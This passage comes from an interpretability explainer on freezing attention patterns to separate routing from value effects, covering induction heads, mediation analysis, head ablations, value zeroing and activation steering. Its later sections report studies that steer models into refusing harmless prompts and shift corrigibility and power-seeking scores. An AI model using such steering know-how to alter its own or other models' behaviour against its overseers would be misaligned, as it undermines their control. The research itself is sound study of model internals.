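The first edit replaces B, so the text begins "Harry Truman". The later "Harry" still matches the earlier one, so the induction head attends to the same place as before and copies "Truman". The frozen-pattern run gives the same prediction, because the edit changed only what the head copies.

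If we restore "Potter" and instead replace the first A, so that the text begins "James Potter", the later "Harry" no longer has an earlier match and the copying stops. In the frozen-pattern run, the recorded weights still direct the head to "Potter", so the model continues to predict it. A researcher who looked only at this run would wrongly conclude that the first "Harry" hardly matters, even though the match depends on it.

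For the simple circuit, the four runs should predict the following:

| Run | First "Potter" becomes "Truman" | First "Harry" becomes "James" |
|---|---|---|
| Base run | Potter | Potter |
| Frozen-pattern run | Truman | Potter |
| Pattern-only run | Potter | No copying |
| Edited run | Truman | No copying |

Replacing B has almost purely a value effect, and replacing the first A has almost purely a routing effect. The two effects are less cleanly separated in real models. Changing "Potter" may shift the pattern slightly, because some induction heads also match tokens further back and a head computes its key from everything in the residual stream. Some of the previous-token head's record of "James" may also end up in the value at "Potter", in which case a small part of the effect of changing "James" would remain even with the pattern frozen.

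Replacing the later "Harry" changes the query, so an ordinary run would lose the match. Freezing the attention pattern hides this loss. But the current token still affects the logits directly through the residual stream, so the frozen-pattern run still reflects which words the model has learned usually follow the new name.

Gradient-based attribution methods, which estimate a token's importance from the effect of tiny changes, can miss the first "Harry" too. Elhage and colleagues point out that when an induction head attends very confidently to one position, a small change in the key barely changes the attention weights, so these methods give little credit to the token that made the match possible. Swapping the token and letting the patterns change avoids this problem, which makes the edited run worth doing even when the frozen run is the main interest.

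### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians faced the problem of separating direct from indirect effects long before transformers. A drug may act on a disease directly, and it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. Causal mediation analysis separates these two effects, with the drug as the treatment and the aspirin as the mediator. In a freezing experiment, the edit is the treatment, the attention patterns are the mediator, and a logit or another output is the outcome.

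*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, originally 2001) defines the two effects by mixing conditions as the four runs do. The natural direct effect is the change in outcome when the patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The value effect, which is the frozen-pattern run minus the base run, is a natural direct effect. The natural indirect effect is the change when the patient doesn't get the drug but takes the aspirin they would have taken with it. The routing effect, which is the pattern-only run minus the base run, is a natural indirect effect.

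The natural direct effect of an edit includes effects that pass through many heads and MLPs, as long as they don't involve a changed attention pattern. Interpretability research often uses "direct effect" more narrowly, to mean what a component adds to the logits without passing through any later layer.

Other researchers define the indirect effect as whatever remains after subtracting the direct effect from the total. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) does this, and its definition corresponds to the loss under freezing. In the example, this version of the indirect effect is −0.5, while Pearl's is −1.0. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* keeps them apart by calling an effect "pure" or "total", depending on whether the other variable stays at its untreated or its treated level:

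| Comparison | Example | Name in mediation analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen-pattern run − base run | −1.5 | Pure natural direct effect |
| Edited run − frozen-pattern run | −0.5 | Total natural indirect effect |
| Pattern-only run − base run | −1.0 | Pure natural indirect effect |
| Edited run − pattern-only run | −1.0 | Total natural direct effect |

The first two rows add up to the total change of −2.0, and so do the last two. These are the same two splits as before, and the introspection study uses the one in the last two rows. Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of undoing the treatment. In the example, undoing the edit while keeping the edited weights raises the output from 1.0 to 2.0, so the total effect is −1.0 − 1.0 = −2.0. The natural direct and indirect effects sum to the total in linear models, but not in general.

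The difference is the interaction, which epidemiologists call the mediated interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a formula for it that combines the same four outcomes with the same signs. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue that the interaction can be informative, though they note that analysts often treat it as a nuisance. It seems informative in transformers too, since a large interaction suggests that the new attention patterns and the new content work together. A researcher who merges the interaction into one of the other terms won't see this.

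A researcher can also freeze a handwritten or averaged pattern instead of the one from the base run. This measures what Pearl calls a controlled effect, in which the experimenter chooses the mediator's value, rather than a natural effect. Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because this patient takes no aspirin without treatment. The controlled direct effect isn't zero if the experimenter gives the patient aspirin either way. Similarly, freezing a handwritten or averaged pattern may give a different result from freezing the base run's pattern, especially if the chosen pattern attends to a position that received little or no attention in the base run.

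In medicine, natural effects are hard to measure because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Estimating them requires assumptions that *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) says may be too restrictive for many health studies. With a neural network, a researcher can run the same prompt under all four conditions and measure each effect for that prompt. However, the two mixed runs combine patterns and content that the model wouldn't produce together.

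Vig and colleagues did this in their study of gender bias in GPT-2. They measured the ratio of the model's probability for the continuation "was screaming" to its probability for "was caring", which indicates whether the model links the pronoun to the farmer or the nurse. Across a set of such sentences, swapping the pronoun raised this kind of ratio by 25% on average in GPT-2 small and 105% in the largest version. When they intervened on all heads at once, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every version except the smallest. They suggest that part of the direct effect may come from the pronoun itself, since "he" might make "was caring" less likely whatever occupations the sentence mentions.

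The direct and indirect effects also came close to summing to the total, which surprised the researchers because the model is highly non-linear. The interaction must therefore be small, meaning that changing the patterns has about the same effect whether or not the pronoun has changed. Since the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect, freezing all the patterns would have removed more than half of the pronoun's effect in most of the models.

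Effects may not add up this neatly elsewhere. In another experiment in the same study, Vig and colleagues changed an occupation word and measured the indirect effects through individual neurons. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. For attention heads, the corresponding sums differed from the joint effect by at most 11.3%.

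## Removing heads and value vectors while the routing stays fixed

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues used frozen patterns to remove the effects of virtual heads (pairs of heads that act as one), which no single activation contains. They had left virtual heads out of their analysis of a two-layer model because they found little V-composition between its heads. But a model with 12 heads in each of two layers has 144 such pairs, and pairs that hardly matter individually could still matter together.

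The natural check is to remove all the pairs at once and measure how much worse the model predicts. We can remove an ordinary head by setting its output to zero, but a pair of heads acting as a virtual head has no output of its own. It appears only as a term when we multiply out the model's equations, and the number of terms grows exponentially with depth.

### Adding back one head at a time along each path

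Elhage and colleagues got around this by running the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns forced into place. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream instead. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. Record the loss.
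4. Repeat step 3 for longer paths.

Each repetition adds paths through one more head to the logits. In the second run, no head's output is added to the residual stream, so every head reads only the original token vectors and the logits come from the direct path alone. The output each head computes from those vectors is saved. The third run adds these saved outputs to the stream, so the logits include every path through a single head. The second-layer heads in this run also read the first layer's contribution, so their new outputs contain the two-head paths, which reach the logits in the fourth run.

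We can follow this with single numbers. Suppose a token starts with a value of 1, a first-layer head writes 0.5 times whatever it reads, and a second-layer head writes 0.4 times whatever it reads. In the ordinary run, the first head adds 0.5, the second reads 1.5 and adds 0.6, and the final value is 2.1. The later runs give:

| Run | Added by first head | Added by second head | Final value | Paths included |
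|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Direct |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 | Direct and one-head |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 | Direct, one-head and two-head |

The last step adds 0.2, which is the contribution of the two-head path (0.5 × 0.4). The fourth run also matches the ordinary run, as expected, because no path in a two-layer model passes through more than two heads. An attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads would have about 23 trillion paths, but 14 runs would still be enough to sort them by length.

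Freezing the patterns restricts the test to V-composition. Without frozen patterns, the induction heads would lose their matches in the second run, and the loss would reflect broken routing as well as missing paths. Elhage and colleagues note that variants of the algorithm could isolate Q- or K-composition instead.

In their two-layer model, the two-head paths had a fairly small marginal effect on the loss, which supported their decision to concentrate on the direct path and the individual heads. A further split suggested focusing mostly on the second layer's heads. The software bug affected only their composition diagram, so this result separately supports ignoring virtual heads in this model.

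The marginal loss reduction from a set of paths depends on which paths the model already has, because the paths' contributions add up in the logits but not in the loss. The algorithm always adds shorter paths first, so if a one-head path and a two-head path both raise the correct token's logit, the easier part of the improvement counts toward the one-head path.

Elhage and colleagues also warn that the result doesn't measure the effect of Q- and K-composition, because the saved patterns preserve their contribution in every run. Pairs of heads can therefore seem unimportant in this analysis, even though a pair of heads forms the induction circuit in the same model.

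"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" suggests that virtual heads may matter in other models. The number of possible pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers, and a virtual head might suit tasks too small to justify a whole ordinary head, such as checking earlier pronouns to see whether a text is in the first or third person. The two-layer result is therefore weak evidence about models with dozens of layers.

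### Removing a single head in two ways

Olsson and colleagues used frozen patterns for a simpler edit in 2022. They removed one head at a time and asked how much it contributed to in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text. They distinguished two ways of removing a head:

- In a **full ablation**, the researcher replaces the head's output with zeros and lets the rest of the model respond. Later queries, keys and values can all change.
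- In a **pattern-preserving ablation**, the researcher zeroes the head's output with all the attention patterns frozen. Later heads lose what the removed head fed into their values, but they attend where they did before.

In an attention-only model, a pattern-preserving ablation subtracts every path through the head from the logits (leaving aside normalisation). In the example above, removing the first head subtracts its own path of 0.5 and the shared path of 0.2, for a total of 0.7. Removing the second head subtracts its own path of 0.4 and the shared path, for a total of 0.6. These sum to 1.3, but removing both heads at once subtracts only 1.1, because the separate ablations count the shared path twice. Scores for individual heads therefore don't divide a model's performance among its heads unless V-composition is small.

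The experiment covered twelve small models, with one to six layers and with or without MLPs. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 snapshots of each model during training and tested each ablation on 10,000 examples of 512 tokens. They didn't run ablations on their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. A bigger model has more heads to remove and each run takes more compute, so they estimated that the compute for a full set of ablations grows with roughly the 1.33 power of the parameter count.

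They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. During a short window early in training, this gap grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats in every model with more than one layer, and induction heads formed in the same window. (A nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss. A gap of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position, as a geometric average.)

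Removing induction heads sharply reduced the gap. From the start of the window to the end of training, almost all in-context learning in the small attention-only models appeared to come from these heads. Olsson and colleagues also compared each ablation's effect on individual tokens with the changes during the window, and found that removing an induction head tended to undo those changes.

Removing most other heads widened the gap between the loss at the 50th token and the loss at the 500th. The proposed explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or by looking back through the text. If an ablation damages the first route, the second has more left to contribute, so the loss falls further by the 500th token. Because the measure is a difference between two losses, a model can score higher on it by getting worse at the start of a text.

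The evidence is weaker for models with MLPs. Removing a head might shift an MLP's inputs enough to disrupt neurons unrelated to the head's function. Or an MLP might normally use two heads but work with either one, so removing them one at a time would make both look unimportant. Normalisation can also hide the loss of one of two similar heads by rescaling what remains. Olsson and colleagues call the ablation evidence for these models only suggestive. Some results were also odd. For example, in the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on in-context learning from removing the others.

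#### Which head gets the credit

In the attention-only models, the induction heads formed in the last layer, where the two ablations must give the same result. The main finding for these models therefore doesn't depend on freezing. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, more of the induction heads formed in the second-to-last layer, where the choice of ablation could make some difference.

Freezing matters much more for the previous-token head, because that head mainly affects the induction head's keys. A full ablation stops the copying, while a pattern-preserving ablation removes only what the previous-token head adds to later values and to the logits. That may be very little, so a pattern-preserving ablation can make a head that the circuit needs look almost irrelevant.

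The two ablations measure importance differently, and neither measure is the correct one. Under full ablation, the previous-token head and the induction head both look important for the same copying, since removing either one stops it. Under pattern-preserving ablation, nearly all the importance goes to the head that delivers the copied token. Pattern-preserving ablation is useful for finding which heads write the answer, but a researcher who wants to know which heads the behaviour requires also needs full ablation. A head that looks important only under full ablation probably contributes by affecting where later heads attend. Olsson and colleagues report the pattern-preserving results in their main table and the full ablations in an appendix, so we would expect a previous-token head in a working induction circuit to score low in the main table.

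### Replacing a head's pattern with an idealised one

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a replication in a comment published alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper. His group found induction heads in its own two-layer attention-only models. It then tested the routing directly by replacing a head's attention with a simple handwritten version and measuring how much of the head's usefulness remained.

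The measure compares two increases in loss. Suppose removing a head raises the loss by 0.20, while keeping the head but giving it an idealised pattern raises the loss by only 0.05. The idealised pattern then recovers 0.15 of the 0.20, or 75%. A score near 100% means the idealised pattern captures nearly everything useful about where the head attends.

| Idealised pattern | Loss difference recovered |
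|---|---|
| Previous-token head attends only to the previous token | 99% |
| Induction head attends to exact matches and the first token | About 65% |
| Same, plus matches on the two preceding tokens | About 75% |

The induction head's rule includes the first token because these heads attend to it by default when they find no match, as the follow-up post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* also describes. The extra 10 percentage points come from patterns of the form [A][B][C]...[A][B], where the head can use two matching tokens to choose between several earlier occurrences.

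The 99% for the previous-token head is strong evidence that "attend one position back" almost completely describes its pattern in these models. For the induction head, the textbook rule is a good first approximation, but it leaves out about a third of what the head's attention achieves. Longer matches account for only part of that third, and approximate matches between similar tokens could account for some of the remainder. The replication found some similar fuzziness in how the head's OV circuit copies tokens, but that concerns what the head writes, not where it attends.

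This experiment keeps a head's OV circuit and simplifies its routing, which complements the pattern-preserving ablation, where the head's output is removed and the routing is kept. Together they can show that a head matters and that its attention follows a known rule. An ablation alone can't show that the attention follows that rule, because removing a head that followed a different one would have the same effect.

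### Whether the result extends to few-shot learning

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might also account for most in-context learning in large models, though they ablated heads only in small ones. Later researchers tested this on few-shot learning, where the model completes a new example of a task after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. Many people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, but Olsson and colleagues had measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

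In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ablated the heads that behaved most like induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the model had to say whether four letters formed a repeating pair, such as "X H X H". Given ten examples, Llama-3-8B answered 91.3% correctly. Removing the 1% of its heads that behaved most like induction heads reduced accuracy to 59.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers reduced it to 85.9%.

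They also tried the opposite edit, keeping these heads but stopping each token from attending to tokens that had followed ones similar to it. This blocks the induction pattern and leaves the rest of the head working. Accuracy fell to 65.3%, nearly as far as when they removed the heads. So most of what these heads contributed to the task depended on attending to those positions.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) argue that such experiments attribute another mechanism's effects to induction heads. Some heads produce a function vector, a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as "give the opposite of this word". To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over correct prompts for a task, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much it raised the probability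 of the right answer.

In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads hardly overlapped, and in seven of the models they didn't overlap at all. But in most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction behaviour, and vice versa. Removing the strongest induction heads can therefore remove some heads that carry function vectors.

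Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads whenever they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either type had a similar effect.

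The ranking reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the gap between early and late tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from two meanings of "in-context learning", but not all of it. In models below 160 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing either type of head affected this gap little more than removing random heads, which is hard to reconcile with the strong effects in the small models of 2022. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because Yin and Steinhardt's models had MLPs and they replaced head outputs with averages instead of zeros.

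The blocking experiment doesn't settle the dispute either. A head that builds a function vector may also need to read the answers that followed similar inputs, so blocking those positions could disable either mechanism. I think Yin and Steinhardt have the better evidence on few-shot accuracy in larger models because of their control, but induction heads may still play a role earlier in training. Many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads and changed later in training, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw a change in the other direction.

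Their ablations also let later attention patterns change. The drop after removing function-vector heads might occur because later heads lose the content of the function vector, or because they attend to the wrong places without it. Repeating the ablations with frozen patterns would distinguish these two causes. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) leaves the same ambiguity. It zeroes the outputs of selected heads and leaves their queries, keys and softmax unchanged. This avoids redistributing attention weight within those heads, but attention patterns in later layers can still change, so it is a full ablation in Olsson and colleagues' terms.

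### Removing one token's value vector

Removing a head shows what it contributes across a whole text, while value zeroing measures how much one position uses information from another within a single layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced the method for encoder models such as BERT, in which a position can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

To measure how much position i depends on position j, the researcher sets the value vector at j to zero in every head of the layer and leaves the attention weights unchanged. The rest of the layer, including its MLP and normalisation, runs as usual. The score is the cosine distance between the layer's original and new outputs at i, so a larger score means the output's direction changed more. Repeating this for every pair of positions gives a table like an attention pattern, with measured effects in place of weights.

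The researcher doesn't need a recorded pattern for this, because changing values can't affect the attention weights in the same layer, and the measurement stops before the next layer. Deleting the token from the layer's input would also change the queries and keys. If a film review contains two words of praise, deleting one might lead the model to attend more to the other. The output would then barely change, and we might wrongly conclude that the model hadn't used the deleted word.

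The toy head from earlier, with weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 on values of 10, 4 and 0, shows how value-zeroing scores can differ from attention weights. The second and third positions have equal weights, but zeroing the second value lowers the output by 0.43, while zeroing the third changes nothing. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector would also show this difference. Value zeroing also accounts for the effects of the residual stream, normalisation and the MLP.

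#### Testing the scores on grammar

A method like this is hard to check because nobody knows independently how much each token contributes. The researchers therefore chose sentences in which one word determines the answer. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", they hid "do" and had the model choose between "do" and "does". The correct choice depends on "pictures", which they call the cue word. They fine-tuned on half of 4,276 such examples and tested on the other half. BERT chose correctly 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% afterwards, so it must have been using the cue words somehow.

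Among methods that measure mixing within a layer, value zeroing gave the cue words the largest share of the total score. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores, probably because heads put so much weight on uninformative tokens. The pattern was similar in RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

Two further tests asked whether the scores track what the model does. The first trained a classifier to tell from the hidden word's vector at each layer whether the answer was singular or plural. If a method is right about where the model uses the cue word, its scores for the cue should be higher in layers where the classifier does better. The second replaced each input token with a blank and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell, then compared this with scores combined across all the layers. The table gives the rank correlations for BERT, before and after fine-tuning:

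| Method | With classifier performance | With the effect of blanking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Weights scaled by vector length | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

Value zeroing has the highest correlation in both tests, but the two tests don't support it equally strongly. The first compares only the 12 layers in this version of BERT, so the lead over scaled weights could easily be noise. Both methods clearly beat raw attention, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from taking the value vectors into account. The second test covers many more tokens, but even its best correlation is only 0.31.

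The correlation may be low partly because blanking an input token lets every attention pattern change, which value zeroing deliberately prevents. A token that matters mainly because it directs attention elsewhere could have a large effect when blanked but a small value-zeroing score. The two measures shouldn't agree perfectly even if both are accurate, so we can't tell from the low correlation how much of the disagreement is error.

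Combining layers brings back the problem of the previous-token head in another form. The researchers used rollout, which multiplies the tables of successive layers together. Suppose we apply rollout to "Harry Potter ... Harry" in a model with an induction circuit. The representation at "Potter" depends on the first "Harry" in an early layer, and the later "Harry" depends on "Potter" in a later layer, so the product correctly gives the first "Harry" some credit. But the multiplication treats its influence as content passed through two sets of values. In the circuit, the first "Harry" matters because it changes the key at "Potter", and zeroing a value vector in the induction head's layer doesn't change that key.

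## Whether an added steering direction needs new routing to work

Steering adds information to a model, unlike ablation, which removes it. Every later head reads a steering vector in the residual stream through its queries and keys as well as its values, and studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about which of these routes steering needs.

### Steering a model to refuse

Cheng and colleagues built their main steering vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged the residual stream over each set, at one layer and one position near the end of the prompt, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Adding this vector makes a model refuse harmless requests. They added it at a single layer (15 in Gemma 2 2B, 12 in Llama 3.2 3B and 20 in Qwen 3 8B) but at every position, including each newly generated token.

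They then tested the models on 100 harmless prompts and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Without steering, the models refused at most 1% of such prompts. The table gives the share they refused under steering, first with the model otherwise intact and then with one route blocked at a time:

| Condition | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
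|---|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Attention patterns frozen | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| Value vectors frozen | 43% | 1% | 51% |
| Steering vector removed from value inputs | 65% | 11% | 81% |
| Steering vector removed from MLP inputs | 71% | 47% | 38% |

Freezing the patterns causes a loss of 3 to 11 percentage points here. The researchers froze them afresh for every generated token. The 8.83% in the paper's summary also covers steering in the opposite direction, and is the average of six losses ranging from 3 to 15 points. Freezing the value vectors causes a loss of 64 points, averaged the same way.

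The frozen-value run leaves the attention patterns free, but it also still lets the steering vector reach the MLPs and the final logits directly, so it isn't an exact counterpart of the frozen-pattern run. Those direct paths are probably why Qwen still refused half the prompts. In Qwen, removing the vector from the MLPs' inputs reduced refusals far more than removing it from the heads' value inputs, while in Llama, removing it from the value inputs had the larger effect. "Refusal steering works through values" is therefore a fair summary for Llama but an incomplete one for Qwen.

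#### The steering value vector

The fourth row of the table isolates a term that Cheng and colleagues call the steering value vector. When a head reads a steered residual stream, its value at each position contains a contribution from the steering vector. If s is the steering vector, α its strength, γ the normalisation's learned weights and r_j the root mean square at position j, the head's output at position i gains

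α · (Σ_j A_ij / r_j) · W_OV (γ ⊙ s)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The last part, W_OV (γ ⊙ s), is the steering value vector. It depends on the head and on s, but not on the prompt. The prompt and the attention pattern affect only the number in brackets, which scales it.

This largely explains why the patterns matter so little. The attention weights sum to one, so if r_j were the same at every position, the number in brackets would be 1/r wherever the head attended. The toy head from earlier has weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If steering adds 2 to all three values, the output rises by 2 whatever the weights are, so the head doesn't need to attend to any particular position to pick up the added direction. If an edit adds 2 only at the second position, the output rises by 0.21 with the original weights and by 0.94 if that position's weight grows to 0.47.

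To measure this term's effect, the researchers subtracted the normalised steering vector from the input to every head's value computation and let the rest of the steered run proceed. This caused an average loss of 47 points, about 73% of the loss from freezing the values. Freezing causes a larger loss because it also removes the changes that earlier steered heads and MLPs made to the values.

The steering value vectors can also be easier to interpret than the steering vector. Cheng and colleagues multiplied them by the model's final matrix to see which tokens scored highest, a technique called the logit lens. For one head in layer 16 of Gemma, the top 20 tokens included "prohibition" and "forbidding". In Llama, the logit lens produced nothing meaningful for the steering vector, but several steering value vectors gave high scores to tokens related to refusal or harm. The researchers selected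 the tokens they display, so this is better evidence about particular heads than about the whole mechanism.

#### A second line of evidence, and its limits

Cheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the steered answers, using gradients averaged over ten steps between the unsteered and steered states. The most important connections led into values, MLPs and the final output, and almost none led into queries or keys. About 10% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect.

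Gradients can miss the importance of keys, as they do with induction heads, so this result alone would be weak evidence. But the frozen-pattern runs don't rely on gradients, and the results of the two methods agree.

However, this agreement covers only one concept. The researchers studied refusal at one layer per model, in models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and they note that some findings may be unique to refusal. Vectors learned by two other methods used largely the same connections, with an overlap of about 90% or more, even though they pointed in rather different directions. But the researchers ran the freezing experiment only on the vector made by subtracting averages.

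### When a change in scores moves attention

A steering vector can also act entirely through routing. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied query-space steering, which adds a vector r to a head's queries and leaves its keys and values alone. At each earlier position j, this changes the attention score by

λ r · k_j / √d

where λ is the steering strength and k_j is the key. The softmax ignores any amount added equally to every score. If the toy head's scores rise from 2, 0 and 0 to 3, 1 and 1, its weights stay exactly the same. Steering therefore changes the pattern only if the shift differs across positions, which means that r must line up better with some keys than with others.

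Steering in query space can affect a head's output only by changing its attention pattern. If a researcher froze every attention pattern, the steering would have no effect on any behaviour. Researchers can therefore sometimes tell whether steering needs new routing from where they add the vector, without running an experiment.

#### Applying the condition to refusal steering

Refusal steering changes both queries and keys, so its effect on the scores is more complicated. Suppose the steering vector adds a to every query and b to every key. Ignoring normalisation and the factor √d, the new score is

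(q_i + a) · (k_j + b) = q_i · k_j + a · k_j + q_i · b + a · b

The last two terms are the same for every position j, so they cancel in the softmax. Only a · k_j can change the attention weights, and it has the same form as the shift in query-space steering. Much of the vector's effect on routing therefore cancels when it is added at every position.

The cancellation is only approximate in the models Cheng and colleagues used. Normalisation scales the steering vector differently at each position, and these models rotate their queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the last two terms vary somewhat with distance. The surviving term could also be large. The algebra makes a small routing effect more likely for refusal steering, but the frozen-pattern run was needed to show that the effect was small.

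Adding a vector only at newly generated tokens doesn't produce the same cancellation, because the prompt's keys don't change. *Steering Where to Listen* (2026) uses this approach to steer models that process audio. It gets the vector by contrasting activations under two instructions about the same recording, one to focus on its meaningful part and one to focus on all of it. Adding the vector to the residual stream at each generation step redirects the model's attention over time. A frozen-pattern run would show whether the steering needs that change in attention.

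#### Useful and harmful rerouting

Query-space steering often damages a model's other abilities. To find out whether rerouting was responsible, Luo and colleagues divided the tokens each head attends to into two groups: a focus set, which is the smallest group that receives 80% of the head's attention, and a tail containing the rest. Steering often moved attention from the focus set to the tail, and did so more as it grew stronger. In one example, a model steered towards power-seeking wrongly wrote, while solving a maths problem, that the prompt didn't give the price of a pizza.

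The obvious remedy is to remove from the steering vector every direction along which the keys differ. The researchers tried this in part, removing the directions in which keys vary most. By the time these accounted for 20% of the variance, the steering had largely stopped working, while the model's other abilities had recovered. Query-space steering needs some rerouting to work, so they looked for a way to remove only the harmful part:

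1. Collect the differences between the keys of focus tokens and those of tail tokens on ordinary tasks.
2. Find the few directions that account for 90% of the size of these differences, measured by their squares.
3. Remove those directions from the steering vector, but only in the 20% of heads where the vector disturbs the balance between focus and tail most.

Luo and colleagues call the method Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections, or SKOP. In Llama 3.1 8B, it kept almost all of the steering effect and prevented most of the damage:

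| Measure | No steering | Ordinary query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility, scored from 1 to 4 | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Power-seeking, scored from 1 to 4 | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| School maths problems solved | 75.2% | 22.5% | 66.6% |
| Facts retrieved from a 16,000-token text | 97.8% | 72.6% | 88.2% |

(The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which the steering made the model put its answers in quotation marks.)

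The researchers suspect that SKOP still works because it leaves a head free to redistribute attention among its focus tokens. They haven't tested this directly, and changes within the tail might also contribute. Their analysis covers only query-space steering, since a vector added to the residual stream also changes values and MLP inputs.

If rerouting also causes some of the damage from residual-stream steering, then freezing the patterns might protect a steered model's other abilities without weakening the steering much. Refusal would be a good place to try this, because steering it still works so well with the patterns frozen. Cheng and colleagues measured only refusal in their frozen-pattern runs, so their results don't show whether freezing protects other abilities.

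### Steering a model to a different position

The strongest evidence that steering can depend on routing comes from *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, which studies models that run the same layers several times. In the main task, a walk on a graph, the prompt lists ten nodes and the one node each leads to, and the model must name the node eight steps from a given start. The small models in this experiment have two layers with four heads each, and run them six times.

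After the sixth loop, the researchers changed the model's internal state and ran the same two layers once more, aiming to make this extra loop advance by exactly one node. They made the change with a trained linear map, which multiplies the state at each position by a matrix and adds a constant. Unlike adding a fixed vector, this changes each position in a way that depends on what it already holds. The map can't move information between positions, and the model's own weights stayed frozen.

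To find out what the changed state does, they swapped attention patterns between steered and unsteered runs on the same prompt, while each run kept its own values. They did the same with Ouro, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, on a version of the task in words. Ten people pass a letter along according to rules in the prompt, and Ouro must say who has it after eight steps. The results for the graph task are averages over three models:

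| Run | Graph models | Ouro, out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 39.2% | 0 |
| No steering, with patterns from the steered run | 61.6% | 248 |
| Steering, with patterns from the unsteered run | 68.1% | 0 |
| Steering | 99.7% | 251 |

In the graph models, the total change of 60.5 points is the sum of a value effect of 28.9, a routing effect of 22.4 and an interaction of 9.2. The two effects are similar in size, so attention patterns account for a substantial part of the steering but not most of it. But the researchers swapped only the second layer's patterns at the answer position, so the 28.9 points may include effects of rerouting in the first layer or at other positions.

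In Ouro, routing accounts for nearly all of the steering effect. The researchers tested this by swapping the attention patterns of just 16 heads in the last of four loops. Transplanting the steered run's values into the same heads gave no correct answers, and neither did patterns from an unrelated graph, from the wrong loop or from 16 comparison heads. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern, since a general disturbance of attention doesn't reproduce it.

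#### What the transplanted patterns contain

The Ouro result is less surprising given that the steering begins before the second loop, so the steered run has had time to follow the chain of people by the fourth and last loop. If a head then attends to the sentence that names the answer, its pattern already encodes where the answer is. Transplanting that pattern makes the unsteered run attend to the right place in the prompt.

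Another experiment in the same study supports this reading. Suppose that in the first run, the letter reaches Carol after seven steps and she passes it to David. In the second run, Carol passes it to Emma, but the question starts from someone else and the correct answer is Bob. If the first run's patterns carry a finished answer, transplanting them into the second run should produce "David". If they carry a location, the model should use the second prompt's sentence about Carol and answer "Emma".

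Ouro gave the equivalent of "Emma" in 182 of 256 cases and the equivalent of "David" in none. When the researchers instead transplanted the heads' outputs, which include the content as well as the location, the equivalent of "David" appeared in 240 cases. The patterns therefore determine where the model reads, though value changes in earlier loops could have produced those patterns.

For the graph models, the researchers also trained a second map that makes the extra loop advance by two nodes instead of one. They then swapped attention patterns between the one-step and two-step runs, this time at every position. With the two-step patterns, the one-step run gave the two-step answer 65.9% of the time, up from 0.1%. The reverse swap raised the two-step run's rate of one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. Both runs start from the same state and use the same layers, so the patterns account for much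 of the difference between their answers.

The researchers chose the three graph models because their intermediate predictions sometimes advanced by one node and sometimes by two. This makes the models good candidates for switching, but it also means they aren't a random sample. The transplanted patterns helped some of them more than others.

### One edit that works both ways

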